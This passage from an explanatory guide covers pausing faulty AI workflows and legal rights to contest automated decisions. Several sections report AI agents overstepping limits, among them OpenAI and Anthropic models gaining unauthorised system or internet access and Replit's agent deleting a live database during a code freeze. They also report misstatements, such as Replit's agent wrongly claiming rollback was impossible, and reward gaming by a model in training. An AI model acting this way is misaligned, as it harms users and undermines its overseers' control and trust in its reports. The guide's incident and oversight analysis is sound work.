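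A time limit also helps, because people can otherwise discuss an ambiguous warning for hours. OpenAI adopted one for its own research after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, during a test in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The insurer could allow more time, since a fault affecting a fifth of its claims would spoil only one or two claims in half an hour.

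### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a pause switch and requires that it be used, though amendments in July 2026 postponed both requirements. The high-risk category includes AI for hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance, but doesn't appear to include travel claims.

Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard or reverse its output, and can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that stops it in a safe state. A switch that stops the workflow after it orders a payment but before it records the payment would arguably not meet the safe-state requirement.

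Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend use if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor, and the national authority that supervises the market, without undue delay. It doesn't have to prove the fault first. Neither provision sets out when use may resume, so organisations have to write their own restart conditions.

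These duties mostly concern systems in use. Article 2 of the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. The Act therefore probably would not have required the training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic ordered in 2026.

### Carrying out the pause

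Suppose the faulty prompt went live on Monday morning and nobody can yet tell which claims it affects. On Thursday morning the incident lead pauses the whole workflow.

New claims now go into a holding queue instead of to the model. The web form stays open because some customers must claim by a deadline. Every claim keeps its original arrival time.

The insurer needs to sort the half-finished claims by how far they got. If the model has read the attachments but the workflow has not yet paid anyone or sent anything, the insurer can discard the model's output and return the claim to the queue. If the payment has gone out but the letter hasn't, a handler should finish the claim, because starting again could pay the customer twice. If the workflow ordered a payment and never received a reply, somebody has to check with the bank before doing anything else. Engineers can make this easier by having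 the workflow record each outside action before and after it happens. They can also give every payment a unique reference, so that the payment system rejects a second order with the same reference.

The insurer then revokes the workflow's credentials, the keys and passwords it uses to reach the payment system and send letters. If the workflow is leaking data, the insurer has to do this first, even though cutting off access midway will leave more claims half-finished.

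Telling the model to stop is no substitute for removing its permission to act. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs software for its users. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, recounts that the agent deleted Lemkin's live database, although he had told it to touch nothing during a code freeze. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete. Replit responded mostly by changing what the agent could reach. Fortune (2025) reports that the company introduced automatic separation of development databases from live ones, improved rollback, and planned a "planning-only" mode in which users can discuss changes without risking their code. The planning-only mode resembles the insurer's pause on payments and letters.

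An engineer should copy the current prompt, model version, policy documents and records of recent runs before anyone restores an old prompt. Copying them shouldn't delay the pause.

Customers still need decisions while the workflow is paused. The insurer receives about 333 claims a day, which would take 67 hours at 12 minutes each. Its two handlers together work about 15 hours a day, so a fully manual fallback would fail within a day. The insurer needs a simpler way to handle easy claims. Ordinary software could pay small claims for cancelled flights when the airline confirms the cancellation, leaving the handlers free for urgent claims and possible declines. The handlers should occasionally practise working this way, because someone who has spent a year checking a model's recommendations may be slow at deciding claims without them.

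The fallback also shouldn't depend on the same provider, because someone else can pause a deployer's workflow without giving it a chance to prepare. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended its latest models amid a crackdown by the Trump administration. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that the suspension annoyed security and technology companies.

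Finally, the insurer tells waiting customers that their claim has arrived, when they can realistically expect a decision and how to reach a person if the matter is urgent. Microsoft's team has found that people will put up with a problem but not with doubt about whether anyone is in control. An automatic message that the claim "is being processed" would be untrue and would make that doubt worse.

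### Repairing finished claims

The number of claims to repair is

*cases per day* × *share affected* × *days until stopped*.

If a fault affects 20% of the insurer's claims for three days, the insurer has about 200 claims to reopen (333 × 0.2 × 3). At 12 minutes each, they take 40 hours. If the fault runs for three weeks, the insurer has 1,400 claims to reopen, which take 280 hours, or nearly a full month for both handlers.

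The last term counts days until the insurer stops the fault, so each day spent arguing about the cause after somebody notices it adds another 67 claims. The calculation also assumes that the insurer can identify the affected claims. If its records don't show which prompt handled each claim or how the model read the dates, handlers must check all 1,000 decisions from those three days, which takes 200 hours instead of 40.

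A few kinds of work can be put back as they were. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model in training, was gaming its rewards. It discarded three days of training, returned to a saved copy from before the behaviour appeared and changed the training tasks so that the model would not learn it again. It could do this because it had kept the earlier copy and the unwanted result existed only inside its own systems.

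A declined claim is different, since the customer has already read the letter. The insurer needs a compensating action, a second action that undoes the effect of the first as far as possible. After a wrong decline, the insurer corrects the decision, pays the claim and apologises. After a double payment, it asks for the money back, and after cancelling a policy by mistake, it restores cover from the original date. The insurer keeps both actions in its records, in order, because this is the right way to keep accounts and lets an investigator see what happened.

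The compensating action can come too late. A customer may have borrowed money at high interest, or missed the deadline to claim from the airline instead. Refunding the interest would help in the first case, and in the second the insurer might have to pay what the airline would have paid. Some actions have no remedy. Vanlightly gives the example of an email sent to the wrong person, who can't unread it, and notes that a permanently deleted file is lost unless someone had made a backup. The insurer should therefore list every action its workflow can take, with the compensating action beside it. If an action has no compensating action, a person should approve it beforehand.

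Vanlightly borrows several safeguards from databases. A journal records each operation before it takes effect, so that someone can reverse or at least reconstruct it. Versioned data keeps the old value when a new one arrives. An append-only log keeps mistaken entries and adds corrections as new ones. A read-only backup is a copy that the system that caused the damage cannot change.

The faulty system shouldn't carry out the repair or be used to judge whether repair is possible. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered his data. The Stack blamed part of the alarm on Lemkin for believing the agent. Vanlightly describes a similar failure by Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. It tried to create a folder, didn't detect that the command had failed, and destroyed a user's files by trying to move them into the nonexistent folder. When the user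 asked it to undo this, it looked for the files in that folder. In both cases, the agent had incorrect information about what it had done. The insurer's model likewise hasn't detected that it misread the dates, so handlers should reopen the 200 claims from the original documents.

### When to restart

The incident lead should write the restart conditions on the day of the pause, before the backlog creates pressure to relax them. For the misread dates, the insurer might require that the corrected prompt read the dates correctly in all 200 affected claims over several runs, and that a new monitor alert staff to any jump in claims declined because of their dates. Someone other than the workflow's owner should confirm that both conditions are met.

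A fixed date is a poor condition for ending a pause, because time alone doesn't fix a fault. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made this argument about AI development in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She said laboratories should take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delay for a fixed period.

OpenAI's first pause of 2026 partly followed that principle. Its two triggers were the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might be exceptionally capable at cyberattacks. The second trigger was a change in what the system could do, rather than a failure by Astra. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which work could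 resume.

For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. The company announced this on 18 August. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products were continuing at that point, while the largest planned runs remained on hold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a large run restarted on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. The full restart therefore extended beyond the two-week pause, and the riskiest work generally had to meet stricter requirements.

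The next pause came within weeks. On 20 September an agent in a training run gained internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safety case, the argument that the run was safe enough to proceed, had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in those controls. A false assumption behind a workflow's approval is a useful trigger for a pause in any organisation. If the insurer approved its workflow because handlers would see every decline above $2,000, it should pause those declines as soon as it learns that some bypassed the handlers, even if each one was correct.

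OpenAI decided to restart only after confirming that the gap was closed and carrying out further red-teaming, which means attacking its own defences to find weaknesses. It also decided not to resume training the model involved. Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organisation Nightingale, asked in Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) whether the company would find the root cause or apply a superficial fix and carry on as quickly as possible.

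OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. The pause had lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company barred internet access during training and fixed previously unknown flaws that the red-teaming had found. These changes were more than superficial, but OpenAI itself judged whether its conditions for resuming had been met. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in its internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

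Anthropic also restarted its paused work in stages. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, it halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted its own. Both were running again by 31 August, but outside evaluators now had to meet conditions such as checking before every evaluation that the test environment was sealed, and using a monitor that could end a run. Anthropic had also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks on which a model trains, for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by that date, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review and others pending an improved monitor.

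Anthropic had used a stricter version of this approach in April, when it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to use. Meeting restart conditions for one part of a system doesn't make the other parts safe. The freeze covered training, but the incidents that Anthropic reported in July took place in evaluations. The company attributes them to a misconfigured outside test environment that left internet access open, and to two failings in the models. In its preliminary view, the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real, and they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also suspects that flawed training tasks that its checks had missed may have contributed.

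### Restarting in stages

The insurer can start by having the model draft decisions and handlers send them. If handlers check 300 claims and find no misread dates, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the true rate of misread dates is below 1%. The 1% comes from a rule of thumb, which is to divide three by the number of clean cases. Checking a date takes about a minute, so this first stage takes about five hours of work.

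The workflow can then send a small share of decisions by itself, and a larger share later. Small stages are safer but provide evidence slowly. At 5% of claims, the insurer sees about 17 decisions a day and would need 18 days to see another 300. At 25%, it would need less than four days. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of a repair.

Work that queues up during a pause is a further risk. In March 2026, according to a status report by OpenAI (2026), an automatic safety switch had paused some of the company's scheduling operations, which assign computing capacity to its models. Other software kept queuing changes based on information that was going out of date. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took so much capacity out of service that customers had errors and delays for about 30 minutes.

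The insurer could make a worse version of this mistake by paying some customers twice. This would happen if handlers paid urgent claims during the pause and the workflow then processed the same claims from the queue. Before releasing each claim, the workflow should check whether someone has already decided it and whether the customer has sent anything new. It should also release the backlog at a limited rate, so that the exceptions don't all reach the handlers at once.

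### The cost of pausing too readily

Pauses are expensive and can interrupt legitimate work. Experts told Fortune that the computing alone for OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. It also warns that Astra's safety checks will sometimes stop legitimate work, including defence against cyberattacks. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports a similar concern about the government's June action against Anthropic. Dozens of security leaders warned that it could weaken American cyber defences by discouraging companies from building tools that find and fix vulnerabilities.

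*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects further pauses as AI develops and new problems emerge. An organisation that expects to pause regularly has good reason to keep the disruption from each pause small.

Microsoft's team considers an unnecessary escalation a minor problem and a late one potentially severe. Whether that holds for a pause depends on how many claims it covers. With the earlier figures of $8 for a review and $200 for an error, sending all 333 daily claims to handlers costs about $2,700 a day, while a fault that causes errors in 20% of claims costs about $13,300 a day. Pausing the whole workflow is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 20%. If the insurer can pause only the claims that the fault would affect, reviewing them costs about $530 a day, and the threshold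 falls to 4%.

These figures leave out the effects of delay, which would be large for a full pause because the insurer doesn't have enough handlers to review every claim. They also hold only if the insurer has identified the right group. If it pauses claims with one airline's receipts but the fault is in the dates, most of the wrong letters will still go out. When staff can't tell which claims are affected, they could pause the most likely group immediately and have a handler check 50 recent decisions from outside it. If the fault affects a fifth of the decisions outside the group, it would almost certainly show up in the sample, and the incident lead would then have grounds for a wider pause.

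## What rights to challenge an AI decision does the law give?

Pausing a workflow protects later customers, but someone whose insurance claim has already been declined needs a way to contest the decision. Her legal right to do so depends on where she lives, what the decision was about and how much of it a person made. In the EU and the UK, she can probably insist that a person reconsider an automatic decline. New rules on automated decisions take effect in Colorado and California on 1 January 2027, but they are unlikely to help her, though they may help someone turned down by a lender.

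These laws also differ in the rights they grant. An explanation, the correction of wrong data and a new decision by a person are separate rights, and several laws grant only one of them.

### The EU's general right

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that software makes alone and that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly agreed. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human intervene, to give their view and to contest the decision. The organisation normally has a month to respond to a request, and can take two more months if it is complex.

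An automatic decline of a travel claim probably qualifies, because it denies the customer money that her contract may entitle her to. A workflow that is lawful for lost luggage claims could be unlawful for illness claims, because these involve health data, such as her doctor's note. The insurer can't base a fully automated decision on that data without her explicit consent or a law that allows this in the substantial public interest.

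Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and European data protection authorities don't let a company avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, made the article harder to avoid in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a woman's credit score, and a lender had then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no effective remedy, since the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to. A company that sells fraud scores to insurers could be in SCHUFA's position if the insurers nearly always decline claims that score badly.

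A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), dealt with what explanation a person is owed. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. Article 15 of the GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court decided that this means explaining, in terms she can understand, the procedure and principles actually used to get from her data to the result. A complex formula isn't enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

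The court's suggestion would work well for the misread dates. A letter with the wording "we would have paid if your trip had started on 4 May instead of 5 April" lets the customer spot the mistake at once, because her trip did start on 4 May. The wording "Your trip fell outside the insured period" might leave her searching through the policy.

### An explanation without a review

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the AI's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also applies when a person made the final decision using the system's output. But it doesn't give anyone a right to have the decision reviewed, and it sets no deadline for the explanation. Someone who learns from the explanation that the system used the wrong income has to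 use another law, such as the GDPR, to get the decision changed.

The right is also hard to use for now. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most duties for high-risk uses such as hiring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. A lawyer could argue that Article 86 already applies because it is in a different chapter from those duties, but the article depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the postponed part.

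### Platform workers and platform users

The EU's Platform Work Directive has much more detailed rules for people who find work through an app, such as couriers and drivers. Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons for such a decision, or for refusing to pay, no later than the day it takes effect. It must also name a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the decision. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must give a precise, reasoned answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it quickly or pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, including changing the system or ending its use. This last duty is unusual because most laws on appeals require an organisation to fix only the decision being challenged.

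The rules cover even decisions that AI only supported, so a platform can't avoid them by adding a nominal reviewer. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive doesn't by itself bind a private company, so a courier in a state that missed that date can't directly enforce the two-week deadline against the platform. The courier can still ask a court to interpret existing law in line with the directive.

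The Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a separate right to complain. When a platform removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account, it must give its reasons and disclose whether it used automated means. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the platform can't decide complaints by automated means alone. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Small platforms are exempt.

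Article 21 also lets users take a dispute to an outside body certified by the national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for a very complex dispute. Users pay little or nothing, but the body can't force the platform to accept its decision.

### The UK's newer rule

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. The EU rule prohibits fully automated significant decisions, with some exceptions, whereas the UK rule generally permits them if the organisation provides safeguards. The UK still strictly limits such decisions when they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and arrange for a human to intervene if they ask.

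The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This addresses rubber-stamping more clearly than the EU's wording, although an organisation still has to judge how much involvement is meaningful. In practice, the insurer's customers in London and Paris have similar rights once it declines a claim, but the insurer has more freedom to automate the decision in London. Since June 2026, British organisations have also had to acknowledge complaints about their use of personal data within 30 days.

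### Colorado's right to a human review

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the new law drops the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and the annual impact assessments. The remaining provisions mostly concern individual decisions.

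Colorado's updated AI law covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. It applies if the AI's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome, even if the AI didn't make the decision alone. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that a company isn't exempt just because a person reviews every output.

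Suppose a lender's model misreads a monthly income of $8,100 on a payslip as $1,800 and recommends refusing a loan. The lender must have told applicants beforehand that it uses such a system, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of the refusal, it must send the applicant a plain description of the decision and the AI's role, an explanation of her rights, and a simple way to request more information. If she asks, she can learn the system's name, version and developer, and what data it used.

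She can then request instructions for seeing and correcting inaccurate data. She can also request human review and reconsideration, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a limit that doesn't apply to correction. The right to correct data covers facts, not opinions, predictions or scores, so she can have her income corrected but can't demand a better credit score. For that, she needs the lender to reconsider the decision using the correct income.

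The travel insurer's customer would probably have none of these rights in Colorado. An insurer subject to the state's separate law on insurers' algorithms counts as compliant in its insurance business, though its hiring is still covered.

### What counts as meaningful human review

Colorado's five-part definition is one of the most detailed in these laws, and it's a useful standard even for organisations outside the state.

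The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, so an employee who can only send a note to the lending department doesn't qualify.

The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available, which for the refused loan is the payslip. If the reviewer sees only the $1,800 figure that the model extracted from the payslip, the figure looks clear and the refusal looks correct.

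The reviewer must have training in how to conduct the review. The statute doesn't specify how much.

The reviewer must not default to the system's output. This is the hardest part to prove, because a reviewer who agrees with the system may have checked the case thoroughly or not at all. Notes of which documents the reviewer opened, and what the reviewer found in them, are better evidence than a signed statement that the review was independent.

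Finally, the reviewer needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, its main limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors behind it. The developer doesn't have to reveal source code or model weights. Meeting this requirement could still be difficult with a language model, which can produce a convincing reason that had little to do with its answer. A lender could comply more easily if the model only read the payslip and ordinary software applied the income rule, because anyone could then trace the refusal to a particular number.

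A review can meet all five parts of the definition and still miss the error, for the reasons that experiments on automation bias have shown.

### Colorado's rules and the lawsuit

The statute leaves many details to the attorney general, whose department published draft rules in August 2026 and a revised draft in October. The statute requires a description of the decision and the AI's role, and the August draft (Colorado Department of Law, 2026) also requires the principal reasons. These must be specific, such as the applicant's credit score and length of employment, rather than a reference to the company's "internal standards or policies". If a score was one of the reasons, the letter must give the score and the data behind it. A company that can't accurately explain why its system influenced the decision doesn't comply with the draft.

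The same draft includes a sample letter for a denied home insurance claim. The reasons given are the customer's earlier claims and "inferences about your likelihood of submitting future claims based on your geographic location". This is specific enough for the customer to see that part of the decision had nothing to do with her damaged house.

The October draft keeps the requirement to give specific reasons. According to National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus*, it would also make companies pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while they correct the data. Jones Walker reports that a company would have 10 days to acknowledge a request for review and 45 to complete it. A 45-day wait may be tolerable for someone refused a loan, but a rejected job applicant could win her review after someone else has already started the job.

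The department adopted final rules in November. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, they set out when a company may decline a request for human review, which should make "commercially reasonable" less open-ended. The rules still needed a formal opinion from the attorney general and publication before taking effect, as Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains. Most published guides describe earlier drafts, so companies should take their deadlines from the adopted text.

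A lawsuit may delay or prevent enforcement. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the old law in April 2026, and the US Justice Department asked to join, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Both sides then agreed to an order that also covers the replacement law. xAI has 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask the court to block the law. According to Jones Walker, the attorney general may not act on any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. If so, the attorney general could never act on those early violations, even after the ruling, though they could still lead to discrimination claims under other laws.

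Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That’s Not Enough* describes a proposed policy statement in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, suggests that federal law may override even this narrower version.

### California's choice between an opt-out and an appeal

California's rules come from its privacy law and apply only to larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data. They cover decisions to provide or deny financial services, housing, education, employment or health care, but don't list insurance.

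A business must normally let people opt out of having an automated system make such a decision about them. It can avoid offering the opt-out if it lets them appeal afterwards to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, adds that businesses need not offer either for some uses, such as a hiring system that assesses only the ability to do the job, and does so accurately and without unlawful discrimination.

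Most businesses will probably prefer to offer the appeal. An opt-out means running a second process for everyone who asks, including people the system would have approved, while only people unhappy with the result have a reason to appeal. The opt-out is better for someone who expects the system to misread her case, perhaps because of an unusual work history. She never has to persuade a reviewer that a decision was wrong.

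California's threshold also differs from Colorado's. Its rules apply only if the system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Taft's *Reminder* (2026), for a decision to count as human, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A bank whose staff meet these conditions is outside California's rules but may still be covered by Colorado's.

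### Are the limits justified?

Businesses can reasonably argue that some decisions are too numerous to review. If 5,000 people apply for one job and software rejects nearly all of them, reviewing every rejection at 12 minutes each would take about 1,000 hours. Few employers would do that for one vacancy, and most of the reviews would change nothing. "Commercially reasonable" allows for such cases. The argument is weaker for the travel insurer. Even if every customer with a declined claim asked for a review, the 2,000 reviews a month would cost $16,000 at $8 each, less than the $40,000 that its 200 wrong declines cost at $200 each.

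The phrase is a problem because the company whose decision is in dispute also makes the first judgement about whether a review is affordable. It may have automated the decision to save the cost of staff who could review it. Someone who disagrees can't sue under the Colorado law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026), but until 2030 a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation first, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature budgeted only $46,190 for the department's extra work in the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, though the law covers lending, hiring and housing across the state.

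The US Chamber of Commerce thinks the rules go too far in the other direction. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects to the October draft's presumption that an AI output influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the output and the decision matched it. He argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer who independently reaches the same answer also triggers the presumption. A company might then see less point in careful review.

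The objection is fair, but the draft lets a company rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. A handler who records a provisional decision before seeing the model's recommendation produces that evidence as part of the job. Without a presumption, the applicant would have to prove what the reviewer was thinking, using records that only the company has.

Crenshaw's complaint about the review standard is less convincing because it leaves out part of the statute. He writes that the draft rules demand more than the statute, which he says requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. The statute also requires primary evidence, adequate information and a reviewer who does not default to the output. His case on disclosure is better, because the draft would require companies to name every source of personal data, including their suppliers' sources, and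 to reveal final scores that someone might use to work out how a fraud model operates.

Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked for stronger rules. Perhaps the most practical criticism comes from Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who filed a comment on the draft. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, she argues that an invitation to appeal is of little use unless people know the grounds of a decision and can investigate what may be wrong with it. In the case of the misread payslip, for example, an applicant who knows only that the lender considered "income data" has no reason to suspect a mistake.

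### What these rights leave out

Most everyday AI output isn't a decision in the sense these laws use. People generally have no right to human review of a chatbot's wrong answer about baggage rules, a poor translation, a search result or a product recommendation. Colorado expressly excludes advertising, search, content moderation and routine customer service triage. It also excludes chatbots that only provide information, if nobody intends them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit using them for such decisions.

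People still have some remedy under ordinary law. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The passenger had to bring a case, which he won under the law of negligent misrepresentation.

A more worrying gap is that Colorado excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for a human reviewer. If a summary leaves out the doctor's note, a handler may decline the claim as a result, and both the handler and the customer will think a person made the decision. The state also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention. Explaining a fraud check in detail would help fraudsters, but an honest customer flagged by mistake needs a review as much as anyone.

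An organisation that operates in several places could offer everyone the same appeal route, with specific reasons, a reviewer who has real authority and an answer within two weeks. That would meet most of the review requirements below, but it would not satisfy the differing rules on notices and sensitive data.

| Law | Who can challenge what | What the organisation must disclose | Who reviews | By when |
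|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Anyone subject to a fully automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | How it used the person's data to reach the result | A person able to change the decision | Usually one month from the request |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No right to review | No deadline; most high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |
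| EU: Platform Work Directive | Platform workers, even if AI only supported the decision | Written reasons for serious decisions, by the day they take effect | The platform, which must also provide a trained contact person | Two weeks from the request |
| EU: Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | Users of all but small platforms, over content and account decisions | The reasons, and whether it used automated means | The platform, under qualified staff; then a certified outside body | No fixed number of days for the platform; normally 90 days for the outside body |
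| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Anyone subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | A person who can intervene | Usually one month from the request |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | People with an adverse outcome in a covered field that AI materially influenced | The decision and the AI's role, within 30 days; details of the system and data on request | A trained person with authority to override, where commercially reasonable | 45 days in the October draft rules |
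| California: privacy rules | People subject to significant decisions in which a larger business's system replaces human judgement | How the system works, its output and how the business used it | A person with authority to overturn, if the business offers appeals instead of an opt-out | 45 days for a request for information, with extensions |

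## What does a usable appeal route look like?

Much of what a customer needs to challenge a decision predates AI. *Designing for Contestation*, for example, bases its proposals for challenging algorithmic decisions on Australian administrative law, which already lets people contest government decisions. An insurer can likewise start from its existing complaints procedure and look for gaps the model creates.

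### Before she appeals

Suppose the workflow misread a customer's travel dates. The letter declining her claim should say that an AI model was involved and what it did. Otherwise, she may assume that a handler read her documents and doubted her illness, and argue about the illness instead of the dates. One sentence is enough, such as "software read your documents and recommended this decision". A line about "automated tools" in the privacy policy would not tell her how her own claim was handled.

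She also needs a reason specific enough to dispute. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists, to learn what people find usable. Nine of the homes were in the Netherlands and seven in Spain, and a third of the participants had little knowledge of AI. Each read a fictional letter that accused them of an illegal rental, mentioned penalties of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone. The researchers based the letter on a system that Amsterdam had designed to help staff prioritise reports of illegal rentals, but had not deployed by January 2024. Participants also saw the factors behind their risk score, such as "street code +3.87" and "floor surface area +0.63".

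All the participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and they couldn't tell why from these numbers. "There has to be a concrete reasoning behind it," one complained. A usable reason gives the rule and the fact, for example "your policy covers trips that start on or after 1 May, and we read your start date as 5 April". Participants who knew little about AI mostly weren't interested in how the system worked, because they couldn't see how to use that information in an appeal. Those with experience of AI fairness wanted to question the model and how it was developed. The insurer could therefore put the reason in the letter and the technical details on a linked page.

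The letter should also say where to appeal. The participants preferred different channels, depending partly on the stakes and the language, but agreed that it should be easy to start a conversation. If the only contact is a general chatbot, some customers will give up, and the insurer may conclude that they accepted the decision.

The appeal form needs room for new evidence, because otherwise the reviewer gets the same file that led to the mistake. It should also show what the insurer already has, so that the customer doesn't resend her doctor's note when the decision depends on the booking. Some facts are hard to prove. Participants saw that it would be difficult to show they had never rented out their home, and some began to question the system itself only in that situation. An insurer that suspects a forged receipt should explain what looks wrong with it before asking the customer to prove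 it is genuine.

### After she appeals

The reviewer should be someone who did not make the first decision. Otherwise the customer is asking the reviewer to admit their own mistake, and will probably get the same answer again. The insurer's two handlers could review each other's decisions, though close colleagues may be reluctant to overturn one another.

Without a deadline, the insurer can in effect refuse an appeal by never answering it, and the customer may miss her chance to claim from the airline while she waits. The law sets some deadlines, but they do little unless missing one has a consequence. For example, the insurer could automatically pay small claims after two weeks without an answer and send larger ones to a manager.

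While the appeal is open, the insurer should suspend the decision's effects where it can. A courier whose account stays blocked during a two-week review loses two weeks' income even if she wins. Suspending a refusal to pay is harder, since it would mean paying. But the insurer can delay cancelling the customer's policy or sharing a fraud warning with other companies, and it could advance money to someone stranded abroad.

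The answer should address each point she raised and name the documents the reviewer checked. If she is told only that "our decision stands after careful review", she can't tell whether anyone opened the booking or whether the case is worth taking further.

If she wins, the remedy has to cover everything the wrong decision affected. Her record has to be corrected as well as the claim paid, because a claim still marked invalid may count against her in the workflow next year. One Delft participant suggested that, after a confirmed false alarm, the reviewer should stop the system from flagging the same person again. A few wanted compensation for the time they had spent contesting false alarms.

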